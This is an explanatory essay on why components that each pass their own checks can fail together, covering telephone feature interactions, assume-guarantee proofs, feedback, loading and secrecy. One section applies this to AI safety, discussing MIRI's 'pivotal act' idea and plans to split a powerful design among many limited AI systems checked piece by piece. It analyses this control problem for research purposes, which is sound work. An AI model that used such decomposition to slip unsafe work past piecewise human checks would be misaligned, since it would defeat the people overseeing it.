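# Interaction failures between separately verified components

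## What does it mean for parts to pass their checks and fail together?

In an interaction failure, every component meets its own specification and passes its tests or review, but the assembled system does something nobody wanted. Such failures occur in aircraft, cars and software. Telephone engineers have studied them since at least the late 1980s under the name "feature interaction".

Features, in this sense, are optional additions to the basic telephone call. They became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control the switches (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). Call waiting sounds a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, and the subscriber can accept the new call. Call forwarding on busy instead sends the second call to another number. Suppose someone who subscribes to both is on the phone when a friend calls. The network can either sound the tone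 or forward the call, and whichever it does, the subscriber loses the other feature, as Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002) explain in *Feature interaction*, a review of the telephone research.

Call waiting can clash with another feature even though neither has a bug. Turner and Magill (2013), in *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems*, say such clashes arise because engineers may design and test the features independently. A tester could try call waiting on its own for a year and never see the problem, because it appears only when a second feature is present.

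A component is a part of a design that people build and check separately from the rest; in the telephone network, each feature is a component. Its specification is the written statement of what it must do. Call waiting, for example, might be required to sound a tone when a call arrives on a busy line and let the subscriber answer. A local check is a test, review or proof that looks only at one component and its stated interface. The full interface is everything through which one component affects another, whether or not the designers listed it. Call waiting and call forwarding affect each other even if no diagram connects them, because both act when a call arrives at a busy line. A global property is a property of the assembled system, such as safety, that no single component has by itself. In the telephone network, one such property is that subscribers get all the services they signed up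 for.

Calder and colleagues also describe a logical form of the problem. Write F₁ ⊨ φ₁ for "feature F₁ satisfies property φ₁", and F₂ ⊨ φ₂ for the same claim about the other feature. Local checks can establish both claims. What remains open is whether the two features, installed together, satisfy both properties:

F₁ + F₂ ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ?

If the answer is no, there is an interaction. For the two busy-line features, the answer is no because their properties contradict each other about the same call. No network could satisfy both, and a careful reader comparing the two specifications would notice the contradiction.

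Other cases are harder to detect from the specifications. Zave describes a subscriber who has call blocking, which stops calls from listed numbers from ringing any phone, and voice mail, which takes a message when a call goes unanswered. A blocked call goes unanswered, so voice mail picks it up and the blocked caller leaves a message. Read literally, both specifications still hold when the features are combined, because no phone rang and the unanswered call reached voice mail. The subscriber assumed that a blocked caller could not get through at all, but neither specification contained that requirement. The logical test catches only violations of properties that somebody has written down as a φ. Calder and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they say that the method depends on the properties chosen.

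The clashing features can also belong to different people. In another case from Calder and colleagues, Ann (their user A) has a screening feature that stops her line from calling Carl, and Ben forwards his calls to Carl when he is busy. If Ann calls Ben while he is busy, the network either connects her to Carl, which defeats her screening, or refuses to forward the call, which defeats Ben's feature. Each person's own set of features is consistent. Calder and colleagues consider such cases very difficult to detect, partly because the features may come into play at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network. *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, a survey of the work from 1988 to 1998, traces interactions to causes as different as conflicting requirements and competition for a shared resource, and argues that no single approach can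 deal with them all.

Zave is emphatic, though, that some interactions are helpful. She imagines a set of busy-line features, each with a priority, and a rule that only the one with the highest priority acts. A lower-priority feature then does nothing, as the designers intended, even though its own description calls for it to act. Manufacturers settle the call-waiting clash with rules of this sort. Under Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, a manual for mobile-call software, diversion on busy must run after call waiting. Avaya's *Interactions for Precedence Call Waiting* covers a closely related pair: the subscriber hears a tone first, and the system forwards the call after a timeout. A designer who knew about only one of the two features could not have written either rule.

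Somebody also has to decide which outcome counts as failure. In one of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call for Alice should go to Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk while Alice is away. It should not go to Carol if Bob is on holiday, Alice has borrowed his office and Carol is Bob's secretary, even though the features and their settings can be identical in both cases.

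### Broken components, wrong specifications and interaction failures

People tend to use "the parts didn't work together" to describe several kinds of problems, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar kind of failure occurs when a component breaks its specification. For example, a programmer makes a mistake, and call forwarding sends calls to the wrong number. More local checking is the right response, since a good enough test of call forwarding alone would reveal the mistake.

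A wrong specification is a different problem from an interaction failure. Suppose the specification for a call-forwarding feature gives the subscriber two seconds to reach the phone before the call moves on. The programmer implements this faithfully and the feature passes every test against the specification, but subscribers hate it. More tests against the same document would not help, because someone has to ask what subscribers need. This problem would arise even if the network had no other optional features.

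A rough test for an interaction failure is to remove the other component and see whether the problem disappears. Call waiting works well for its subscriber until call forwarding is added. The two-second forwarding feature is bad with or without other features, so its problem is not an interaction failure.

After an interaction failure, it is always possible to say that a specification was wrong. If call waiting and call forwarding clash, at least one of the specifications should have covered the other feature, and the manufacturers would see their repair as correcting that omission. This description is much less useful beforehand. Before anyone subscribed to both features, neither specification contained an error that its author could have found by thinking harder about that feature. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, a paper on software for aircraft and other critical uses, makes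 the corresponding point about formal proof. If two teams develop components without knowing about each other's work, it takes luck or unusual foresight for the assumptions of each to match what the other delivers.

In practice, a wrong specification is hard to distinguish from an interaction between sound features, because specifications usually include some description of a component's surroundings. Zave describes a call-waiting feature that suspends every channel to the caller on hold. This was sensible while calls carried only voice, but with a videophone it also cuts off the picture, which should have continued. The failure can defensibly be attributed to either the specification or an interaction between the two features, because the specification was right for the surroundings its author knew, and those surroundings changed.

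Automatic checking of software runs into the same difficulty. *AutoSOUP* (2026), a paper on checking single software components for memory errors, reports that expert-written templates describing a component's surroundings can be imprecise and incomplete, which compromises the check's guarantee. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes NLForge, a tool that uses language models to analyse a program part by part, using summaries in ordinary language. The paper warns that if a summary omits a condition or overstates what a part does, reasoning from part to part can amplify the error. Both papers show why a pass means little without the description that the checker relied on, though neither passage measures how often a system fails as a result.

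### Properties that belong to the whole

Engineers often call global properties "emergent". Here the word means only that the property belongs to the whole system, not that nobody could predict or explain it. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, a set of lecture slides, Rushby asks which component of an aeroplane makes it safe. No single component does, though one can easily make the aeroplane unsafe. Safety depends on how engines, controls, software and crew act on each other, and an inspector can't see those interactions by examining only the flap actuator on a bench.

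Emergence in this sense is also why people build systems, since they want behaviour that no component supplies alone. Rushby worries about the unwanted emergent behaviour, and he distinguishes properties that must hold most of the time from those that must hold all the time. A laptop may lock up now and then, but it must never catch fire. He argues that engineers reason from components to systems quite successfully where most of the time is good enough, and less successfully where a property must always hold. He says this is why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator of civil aviation, certifies whole aircraft and engines (and propellers, he adds in the slides). It considers other components only as parts of those, because its examiners need to see them in the context in which they interact. Rushby describes this practice as becoming ruinously expensive, and he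 aims to make certification by components possible.

### Unforeseen paths and unforeseen behaviour

Rushby divides unanticipated interactions into two classes. In the first, components affect each other along a path nobody had anticipated. In the second, everybody knew about the path, but something unexpected travelled along it.

A simple case of an unanticipated path is a program that writes into the memory of another program on the same computer. The shared memory is then a channel between them, even though the designers intended the programs to communicate some other way or not at all. Rushby's example of unexpected behaviour on a known path is an autopilot that develops a fault and sends bad data to the flight management system over a link the designers intended.

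Rushby describes a subtler case of the same class, in which the known path is a solder joint. Critical systems often use a pair of identical processors that perform the same calculation. A checker compares the results and shuts the pair down if they differ. The solder joint delivers the input to both processors. If it adds resistance, the voltage drops, and one processor may read the weakened signal as a 1 while the other reads it as a 0. Both processors then calculate correctly from different wrong inputs. For some calculations the two answers still match, and the checker passes on a wrong result as safe. After an automated analysis found this possibility, Rushby proposed an easy fix, which is for each processor to send the checker its input along with its answer.

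These cases all begin with a fault in a program, an autopilot or a joint, so they are not strictly interaction failures. Rushby's division also applies when every component works, and Zave gives an example of each class. In the first, Bob emails Alice under an alias, and a remailer forwards her emails to his real address without revealing it. Bob also has an automatic holiday reply on his real address. When Alice writes to the alias, the holiday reply goes directly to her from the real address, and she learns who he is. The remailer did not reveal the address, but the reply bypassed it by a route Bob had overlooked. In the second example, the path is the caller's address, which every call carries. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and his forwarding feature replaces the caller's address with his own because he is responsible for that leg of the call. Carol blocks calls from Alice, but when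 Alice calls Bob, the forwarded call carries Bob's address, so it gets past the block and Carol's phone rings.

The division matters for prevention because partitioning, which blocks every path between components except the permitted ones, can remove the unanticipated paths, but designers must still establish that what travels along the permitted paths is harmless. That remaining work can be large. Rushby's slides describe car makers who developed the engine and its control system separately from the transmission and its control system. The two have to cooperate, for instance when the transmission tells the engine to retard its ignition during a gear change. Integrating the finished components could take six months. The delay came from unanticipated consequences of the interactions and from low-level details such as the timing of the shared data line, not from the ignition message.

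### Why the question matters for AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that whoever first has sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a pivotal act, an action that ends the period in which someone else's AI could destroy the world. Its usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. MIRI expressly does not advocate this and uses it only as a rough gauge of the power needed. It thinks an AI system capable of a pivotal act would itself be dangerous, and others in the field reject planning for one at all. Some hope to avoid the danger by dividing the work. Many limited AI systems would each produce a small part of a very powerful design, people would check every part, and nobody would have to trust any one system with the whole. The plan depends on inferring from "every part passed" that "the design is safe", and that inference fails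 for call waiting and call forwarding. The telephone industry could tolerate this failure. Calder and colleagues note that many systems for handling clashes during a call just end the call, since a single call is cheap and the users are at most annoyed. MIRI expects no second chance with a pivotal act, because a bad enough failure on the first dangerous attempt would leave nobody to try again.

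## When does checking every part prove something about the whole?

Checking every step of a formal proof establishes that its conclusion follows from the axioms. Each statement in the proof must follow from axioms or earlier statements by a fixed rule, so someone can check the steps one at a time, in any order, without understanding the overall argument. Two valid steps cannot interfere with each other the way call waiting and call forwarding do.

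This works because the rules let a step use only the statements it cites. In *Composition*, a paper on proofs about computer systems, Lamport (1998) sets out to prove that a digital clock showing hours and minutes also behaves correctly as a clock showing only hours. One step replaces the formula "the next hour is (hr mod 12) + 1" with "the next hour is 1 if hr is 12, and otherwise hr + 1". Anyone picturing a clock would accept this, but the step cites nothing that keeps hr between 1 and 12. If hr were 25, the first formula would give 2 and the second 26. Lamport repairs the proof by first showing that hr always stays between 1 and 12, then citing that fact. A physical display that relied on the same unstated fact would pass every bench test, because no ordinary clock would send it a 25.

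People often write proofs with larger gaps than this. Lamport recalls that while he and Martín Abadi were working on *Composing Specifications* (1993), they convinced themselves of incorrect results several times, and found the errors only when they tried to write the proofs out in structured steps. A computer can check proofs instead, but Lamport says in *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)* that mechanical checkers make it almost impossible to prove an incorrect theorem and also very difficult to prove a correct one.

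### Contracts between components

Engineers can get a similar benefit for components by writing a contract for each one, stating what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. They can then prove a global property from the contracts by showing that the components meet each other's assumptions, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published an early form of it in 1981 for processes that exchange messages, and Cliff Jones published another in 1983 for programs that share memory.

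The main reason to verify components separately is that it takes less computation. A tool can verify a system by examining every state the system can reach, but Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013) explain in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* that the size of the joined system is the product of the sizes of its components. For six components with 100 states each, a tool examines 600 states if it checks them separately and up to a trillion if it checks them together.

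Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also has property P. The simplest rule covers two components:

- Premise 1: ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
- Premise 2: ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
- Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here M₁ ∥ M₂ means the two components running together, and "true" means no assumption. In words, if M₁ ensures P wherever A holds, and M₂ ensures A in any environment, then the two together ensure P.

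Suppose M₁ is a water heater with its controller and M₂ is a temperature sensor. The property P is that the water, which starts cold, never exceeds 100 °C. The controller takes a reading once a second and leaves the heat on only if the reading is below 95 °C. The water warms by at most 1 degree per second when the heat is on and does not warm when it is off. The assumption A is that every reading is within 2 degrees of the true temperature.

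To check premise 1, one engineer examines only the heater. The heat stays on only after a reading below 95 °C, so under A the water was below 97 °C at that reading and is below 98 °C a second later. To check premise 2, another engineer examines only the sensor and shows that its error never exceeds 2 degrees. P then follows from the rule. If a purchasing department substitutes a sensor with an error of up to 5 degrees, premise 2 fails. The water could then be at 99.9 °C while the sensor reads 94.9 °C, and the controller would leave the heat on.

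The rule is sound because its conclusion follows from its premises by ordinary logic. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) represents each component by a logical formula and the joined system by the conjunction of these formulas, S₁ ∧ S₂. In that notation, premise 2 is S₂ ⇒ A and premise 1 is S₁ ∧ A ⇒ P. Together they imply S₁ ∧ S₂ ⇒ P.

Premise 2 requires M₂ to ensure A in any environment, which is much more than a successful test of M₂ by itself can show. A contract for call waiting would have to list the assumption that no other feature acts on a call to a busy line, and anyone who compared that assumption with the call-forwarding contract would see the clash.

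### Components in a loop

The sensor in this example is accurate whatever the heater does, but guarantees often have conditions. Suppose the data sheet guarantees the 2-degree accuracy only while the water is at or below 100 °C. The heater then needs an accurate sensor to keep the water within that limit, and the sensor is guaranteed to be accurate only while the heater does so. The two-component rule does not cover this case, because its second premise requires an unconditional guarantee.

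If two components each guarantee what the other assumes, it doesn't follow that both guarantees hold. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which each component's output is the other's input. Each component assumes that its input is positive and guarantees that its output is positive. Suppose both copy input to output instantly. Both meet their contracts, but −5 can go round the loop just as well as 5. Neither component then breaks its contract, because the guarantee applies only when the input is positive.

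Lamport shows the same mistake in pure logic. In his example, two components may do anything, and every assumption and guarantee is the same impossible statement. Each component meets its contract because its assumption never holds. Each assumption also follows from the guarantees because a statement implies itself. By the naive rule, the impossible statement would then be true.

AGREE, the tool Backes and colleagues use, avoids the mistake by putting the components in a fixed order. To prove a component's assumption at some time step, it may use what components earlier in the order guarantee at that step and what all components guaranteed at previous steps. In the loop of two copiers, the proof for whichever copier comes first can use only guarantees from previous steps. These do not determine the value arriving at the current step, so the proof correctly fails.

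The proof works if the designers add a delay, so that the first component receives what the second sent one step earlier, and start the loop with the value 5. At step one, the first component's input is 5, so its output is positive, and so is the second component's. The second component's output reaches the first at step two, and the same argument applies to every later step. This induction over time also works for the water heater. The water starts cold, so the sensor is accurate at the first check. The controller therefore keeps the water within the limit until the second check, so the sensor is still accurate then.

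*Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, a Caltech thesis, examines several pairings of component type with contract type. Only one pairing avoids circular dependence. In that pairing, a component must fix its present output before seeing its present input, and its contract must respect the same delay.

Induction over time suits safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Lamport points out that a behaviour that violates a safety property does so at a particular point. So if a system with properly ordered contracts fails, some component was the first to break its guarantee. Everything that component relied on had held up to that point, so it violated its own contract, and a thorough local check would have exposed the violation.

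Liveness properties, which say that something good eventually happens, have no such first moment of failure. For example, two programs might each guarantee to send a message eventually if the other eventually sends one. If neither ever sends a message, neither has broken its contract. An observer could never identify a moment of violation, because either program might still send something. Proving that the messages are eventually sent requires an extra fact, such as that one program sends its first message unconditionally. Lamport says that rules for liveness exist but are more complicated.

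### The cost of finding assumptions

The two-component rule is complete, which means that whenever the joined system has property P, some assumption A makes both premises true. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note that this holds trivially, because A can be M₂ itself. Premise 2 is then just the claim that M₂ behaves like M₂, and premise 1 is the original problem of showing that M₁ together with M₂ has property P.

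The task is therefore to find an assumption A that is much simpler than M₂ but still makes premise 1 true. In the water-heater example, A is the 2-degree limit, which fits in one line even if the sensor has thousands of lines of code. This limit is stricter than necessary, because another second of heat does no harm if the water is at or below 99 °C at a check. The weakest assumption that protects the heater is that the reading is at least 95 whenever the water is above 99 °C at a check. A sensor that misreads cold water by 30 degrees would satisfy it. Weakest assumptions are useful because a sensor that violates this one can let the water overheat, whereas a sensor that violates the 2-degree limit may be harmless.

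In *You assume, we guarantee*, Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that it offered no instant solutions, because success depended critically on building suitable simplified stand-ins for the components. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) describe finding assumptions as a difficult manual process, which they had since automated with L*, an algorithm that learns patterns from examples.

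The automated method works by trial and error. The tool runs M₁ against different sequences of events and records which ones lead to a violation of P. It uses this record to build a candidate assumption, then tests premise 1, followed by premise 2. If premise 2 fails because M₂ can do something the candidate forbids, the tool runs that behaviour against M₁. If this violates P, the tool has found a real failure of the joined system. Otherwise, the candidate was too strict, so the tool relaxes it and tries again. For components with finitely many states, this process always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample.

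Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Breaking up is hard to do*, tested whether assume-guarantee reasoning can verify larger systems than checking the whole system at once. They tried every way of dividing each system in two, using two verification tools, and then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated tasks to see which method would fail first. Assume-guarantee reasoning verified a larger system in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. Because they tried every two-way split, a poor choice of split can't explain the result. However, they used tools from 2008 and divided systems into two parts only. The result also concerns only the method's efficiency, since a proof found this way is as valid as any other.

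In a note on his paper "Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder", Lamport writes that he has long felt that proving a system correct from its components' contracts is "rather silly". Someone who does this has to invent an assumption for each component and check that the composition rule applies. After that, he argues, they still go through the same steps that a direct proof would have needed. He compares this to calculating the strength of a bridge by dividing it into smaller bridges. Bridge engineers instead divide the calculation into small steps, and a step can involve any part of the bridge. On this view, the reliability of formal proof is no argument for checking a system component by component, because the steps of a proof need not match the components.

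Lamport also estimates that the length of a correctness proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the system's detailed description. One textbook-style algorithm took 50 lines to describe, and a memory protocol for a new computer took 1,900, so he expected the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long as the first. By this rule, dividing a system into ten equal parts would make each part's proof a hundredth as long as the proof for the whole, but only if each proof could ignore the insides of the other parts. Lamport doubts that contracts make this possible. He still considers division worthwhile when the parts become small enough for a computer to check exhaustively, and unavoidable when someone wants to use the same component in several systems.

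A more recent comparison, in Dardik and Kang's *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), favours division. They studied a protocol that the company MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent. Their proof for the whole protocol took 1,686 steps. When they split the protocol into three components with contracts, the proofs took 61, 123 and 188 steps, or 372 in total. The gap is hard to reconcile with Lamport's claim that the steps stay the same, though Dardik and Kang wrote much of both versions by hand, and another team might have found a shorter proof for the whole.

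The proof in this study was only partly automated. Dardik and Kang used a tool to search for invariants, which are facts that stay true at every step of a system's operation and imply its safety. The search failed on the whole MongoDB protocol. It succeeded on one component and failed on two others, for which Dardik and Kang supplied the invariants themselves. They also divided the protocol into components and wrote all the assumptions by hand, and they call automating the writing of assumptions a significant research problem. On a smaller protocol, the tool needed 34.82 seconds for the whole and 30.43 seconds for the slowest component. Searching by component was faster there only if the searches ran in parallel, since two of the three together took over 45 seconds.

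Other tools do find the assumptions. In *Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2022) extend the learning method to programs with unlimited numbers of states, and repair the programs when a proof fails. In one example, a program accepts any password number of at least four digits and sends it to a second program, which doubles it. The tool finds that doubling 2⁶³ causes an overflow, so it adds a condition to the first program that passwords must be below 2⁶³. This limit is unnecessary for the first program alone. Most of the examples needed two to five rounds of checking and repair, and the learned assumptions were significantly smaller than the components they stood for. However, the examples were models of communication protocols, and much smaller than an aircraft's software.

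### When local checks suffice

For real systems, engineers mostly write the contracts themselves. Backes and colleagues did so for a flight control system that NASA designed for a simulated airliner, in which four computers send signals to each actuator. One requirement was that the system shall "detect and mitigate" faults, which they considered too vague to prove. They proved the narrower claim that the average of the four signals stays within fixed limits however many units fail.

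The bound on the average of the four computers' signals is a global property, since no single computer controls the average. It depends on contracts that require a failed computer to send zero and the others to multiply their signals by four divided by the number still working. If two computers remain and each would normally send 10, each sends 20, and the average over the four is still 10. A laptop proved the whole system's contract from the four computers' contracts in 7 seconds, and each computer's contract from those of its components in 115 seconds. Bounded signals are necessary but not sufficient for a controllable aircraft, so people still had to judge how much of the original requirement the proof covered.

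An example in the documentation of HAMR, a current toolkit for embedded software, shows why comparing neighbouring contracts is not enough. One component produces a number between −100 and 100, and a second passes it on. A third adds 1, and assumes only that its input is between −1,000 and 1,000, to avoid overflow. A fourth changes any number outside the range from −100 to 100 to the nearest limit. A fifth copies the result to a final component, which assumes a number between −200 and 200. Comparing the last two contracts cannot confirm this assumption, because the fifth component's contract does not mention a range. The proof has to follow the number from the start, where it is at most 100, through the third component, which raises the maximum to 101, and the fourth, which lowers it to 100 again, to the fifth, which leaves it unchanged.

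HAMR divides the proofs of four such properties into 111 small checks, all of which succeed automatically. Some of the checks concern timing. A second number passes through a separate branch of the system, and the two branches may run in either order, so HAMR checks that both orders give the same result. This check would fail if a component in one branch read a value that the other branch writes. The developers call the feature a "usable prototype", and someone still has to add intermediate facts by hand. In the first draft of the example, one check failed because the developers had left out the range of the number reaching the third component. They report that AI coding agents can write and verify such specifications with little human help, but give no figures.

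Both systems depend on the same conditions. If every component meets its own contract, the assembled system has a global property when:

1. **The contracts imply the property.** Somebody must have written the property down, as nobody had for call blocking and voice mail, and it must follow from the guarantees.
2. **Every assumption holds.** Each must follow from other components' guarantees or from stated facts about the outside world. In Rushby's paired processors, the assumption that both receive the same input failed at a solder joint.
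3. **No guarantee rests on itself.** Where contracts form a loop, the proof needs an order or a delay, and for liveness properties something more.
4. **The interface includes every real channel.** A program that can write into another's memory can undo a guarantee that its contract never mentions.
5. **The checker is sound.** The person or tool doing the checks must never pass a false claim.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails one of them may still work. Engineers can check the first three before anyone builds a component. Backes and colleagues hoped to do this and then give the proved contracts to suppliers as specifications. The fourth condition depends on the system as built. HAMR's proofs assume that a component's inputs stay fixed while it runs, that each channel has a single writer, and that no component writes anywhere its model does not list.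 According to the documentation, no machine has checked whether the running software meets these assumptions. Researchers have found bugs in formally verified systems at this kind of boundary between a proof's assumptions and the running software.

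## Which properties can the whole lack although every part has them?

Two components can each be stable, deliver the right voltage, keep a secret or be unable to do harm, and the system built from them can still lack that property. This does not contradict the rules for contracts, because in each case the engineers checked a property of the component alone that does not determine how it behaves once connected. Checking a stronger property often fixes this, but some useful components cannot meet it, and others fail it even though they would have worked.

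### Feedback

Suppose a sound system makes sound reaching its microphone 1.2 times as loud, and a hall returns 0.9 of the loudspeaker's sound to the microphone. These factors are the components' gains. Each component is stable, meaning a limited input always produces a limited output. An engineer who tests the sound system in an open field hears each word once, slightly louder, and then silence. An acoustician who claps in the hall hears the sound fade.

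Together, the two components form a loop with a gain of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. A cough that reaches the microphone comes back 8% louder on each pass, so after 100 passes it would be about 2,200 times as loud (1.08¹⁰⁰). The amplifier reaches its maximum output long before that, and the audience hears a howl.

Even if every component's contract promises that limited input produces limited output, a sound that passes through the components repeatedly can still grow without limit. Induction over time proves that the sound is finite after every pass, but the limit rises by 8% with each pass, so no single limit holds for all of them.

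The repair is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* (2022) gives a version for two stable linear systems, P and C. Write g(ω) for the largest factor by which a system can amplify a signal of frequency ω. The loop is stable if, at every frequency,

g_P(ω) × g_C(ω) < 1.

If the engineer turns the sound system down to a gain of 1.1, the loop gain is 0.99, and the cough fades to 37% of its original loudness after 100 passes. The theorem also lets two teams work separately. One team guarantees that the hall's gain is at most 0.9, and the other guarantees that the sound system's gain is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Neither needs to know anything else about the other's component.

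Even a stable system may not be good enough for the audience. With a loop gain of 0.99, a steady hum at the microphone can grow to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times its original strength before it levels off. Anyone who needs the hum to stay quiet must also set a numerical limit on it and prove that the system stays within that limit.

The small-gain condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a signal can return out of step with the original and partly cancel it. *When Small Gain Meets Small Phase* also gives a condition on phase, which measures how far a system shifts a signal in time relative to its cycle. Roughly, the loop is stable if the two systems' shifts add up to less than half a cycle in either direction. According to *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026), two stable systems form a stable loop if at least one of the two conditions holds at each frequency.

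An engineer who knows only the gains cannot use a more lenient test. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) proves, for a class of linear systems, that a component must have a gain below 1/α to work with every partner whose gain is at most α. A sound system with a gain of 1.2 might work in one hall with a gain of 0.9, but it cannot work in every hall with a gain of 0.9 or less.

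*Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* extends the method to systems with loops inside loops. The analyst starts with the gains of the smallest components, calculates an upper limit on the gain of each combination, and checks every loop along the way. If every loop passes, the whole system is stable.

These upper limits can quickly become too cautious to be useful. Two components with gains of 1.1 and 0.8 pass the check because the product of their gains is 0.88, which is below 1. But the loop they form may amplify a signal by up to 1.1/(1 − 0.88), or about 9.2. Any component that closes a second loop around the first must then have a gain below about 0.11 to pass. A larger gain might be safe, but this check could not confirm it.

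### Loading

An arrow from one component to another in a design diagram suggests that only the first affects the second. Electrical engineers learn early that this is often false. A voltage divider is a pair of resistors that reduces a supply voltage to a lower one. If each resistor is 1 kilohm and the supply is 10 volts, the voltage at the midpoint is

10 × 1/(1 + 1) = 5 volts.

A technician measures 5 volts and passes the divider. Someone then attaches a device with a resistance of 1 kilohm between the midpoint and ground. This device and the lower resistor now act as a single resistance of 0.5 kilohms, so the voltage falls to

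10 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 3.33 volts.

Both resistors are still 1 kilohm, the supply still provides 10 volts, and the device still has the resistance on its data sheet. The voltage fell because the device draws extra current through the upper resistor, an effect engineers call loading.

One repair is to describe the divider more fully. It behaves like a 5-volt source behind a resistance of 0.5 kilohms, so a device of R kilohms receives 5R/(R + 0.5) volts. A data sheet with both numbers would let a buyer calculate the 3.33 volts in advance. The manufacturer could instead require a load of at least 100 kilohms, which would keep the output above 4.97 volts. If neither is practical, an engineer can put a buffer amplifier between the two components. The buffer draws almost no current from the divider and supplies the device from its own power source.

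Living cells have a counterpart, which Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag analysed in *Modular cell biology: retroactivity and insulation* (2008). Biologists build gene circuits in which the protein from one gene switches another gene on or off. Retroactivity is the effect of the second gene on the first, and *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* traces the term to the concept of electrical load.

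The protein controls the second gene by binding to its DNA, and bound molecules cannot do anything else. Suppose that for each additional free molecule, one more is bound. The cell must then make two molecules to raise the free level by one, so in a simple model the first gene responds half as fast as it did alone. The free protein eventually reaches the same level as before, so a biologist who measured only that level would find nothing wrong, even though a signal that rose and fell quickly might no longer get through. Del Vecchio and her colleagues proposed insulating devices that work on the same principle as an electronic amplifier.

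An insulator between two genes cannot remove every effect of one on the other. Besides loading, *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists unknown regulatory interactions, competition for shared resources, and the burden that a circuit places on the cell's metabolism and growth. Even two genes with no connection in the design can affect each other because they share a cell. *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems* argues that biological systems are therefore only "quasi-modular".

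Even so, Nielsen and colleagues had considerable success with insulated components in *Genetic circuit design automation* (2016). Their program, Cello, takes a description of a logic circuit in a language that chip designers use, chooses gates from a library of genes whose behaviour the team had measured, and produces a DNA sequence. The team insulated each gate from the DNA around it. This differs from preventing loading, but both are meant to make a gate behave the same way in different circuits.

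Researchers used Cello to design 60 circuits for the bacterium *E. coli* and built each one as specified, without adjusting it afterwards. 45 of the circuits gave the correct output for every combination of inputs. Across all 60, 92% of the outputs were correct, but a single wrong output makes a circuit faulty. This success rate would be good for a laboratory that can test each circuit and discard the faulty ones, but poor for anyone who had to rely on a circuit without testing it.

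### Secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 to define secrecy. A system has this property if someone who sees only its public outputs can learn nothing about its secret inputs. In *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property but leak secrets when connected.

A simplified version of his example has two components, A and B, which exchange secret messages. Each sends any number of them, at random. A also receives secret messages from outside. At some point A sends a public "stop" signal to B, and each component announces whether the number of secret messages it has sent and received so far is odd or even.

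Each component is secure by itself. If A announces "odd", an observer learns nothing about the messages from outside, because A might have sent one message more or one fewer. The same reasoning applies to B.

Once A and B are connected, both count every message between them. Suppose they exchange 7 messages and A receives 3 from outside. A counts 10 and announces "even", while B counts 7 and announces "odd". The two counts differ only by the messages from outside, so the observer learns that an odd number of them arrived. Random messages no longer hide this, because an extra message from A to B changes both announcements.

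Most properties that engineers verify can be judged one run at a time. If a water heater exceeds 100 °C in some run, that run alone proves the failure. Secrecy, however, is a property of the whole set of possible runs, so no single run can prove an information leak. Suppose component A receives three messages from outside and announces "even". Whether this reveals anything depends on whether A could also have announced "even" after receiving four.

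Joining components can destroy secrecy because connecting A and B rules out some runs, such as those in which A sends 7 messages while B receives 8. The removed runs may be the ones that left an observer uncertain about the secret. Removing runs cannot violate a safety property, since if no run of the heater exceeds 100 °C, neither does any run that remains. Assume-guarantee rules that judge runs individually therefore do not protect against the loss of secrecy.

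McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which the joined system has whenever both components have it. Roughly, a component must be able to conceal a secret message even if a public one arrives immediately afterwards. B fails this test because, if "stop" arrives directly after a secret message, B has no time to send another message that would disguise its count. Checking B alone for restrictiveness would therefore rule it out before it was connected to A.

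Cryptographers face a similar problem. Suppose bidders in an auction submit encrypted bids. With some encryption methods, a rival can turn an encrypted bid into an encrypted bid for one dollar more without learning the amount. A check that tests only whether outsiders can read the bids would pass this system, even though the rival can outbid any bidder.

Ran Canetti's *Universally Composable Security* (2001) sets a much stricter test. The designers first describe an ideal version of the system, in which a perfectly trustworthy party does the job. For the auction, this party would collect the bids in private and announce the winner. They then imagine an arbitrary outside program, the environment, which chooses everyone's inputs, sees their outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The real system passes if, for every attack on it, some attack on the ideal version looks the same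 to every environment, except with negligible probability.

The encrypted auction fails because an environment can distinguish it from the ideal version. The environment can give the honest bidder a random amount to bid and check whether the rival bids exactly one dollar more. In the ideal version, the rival knows nothing about the honest bid and could do so only by luck.

Canetti proved that protocols that pass this test compose. If a larger system is secure when it uses the trustworthy party, it remains secure when designers replace that party with the real protocol, even with many copies running at once. The proof works because the test's environment can be any program, including the rest of the larger system.

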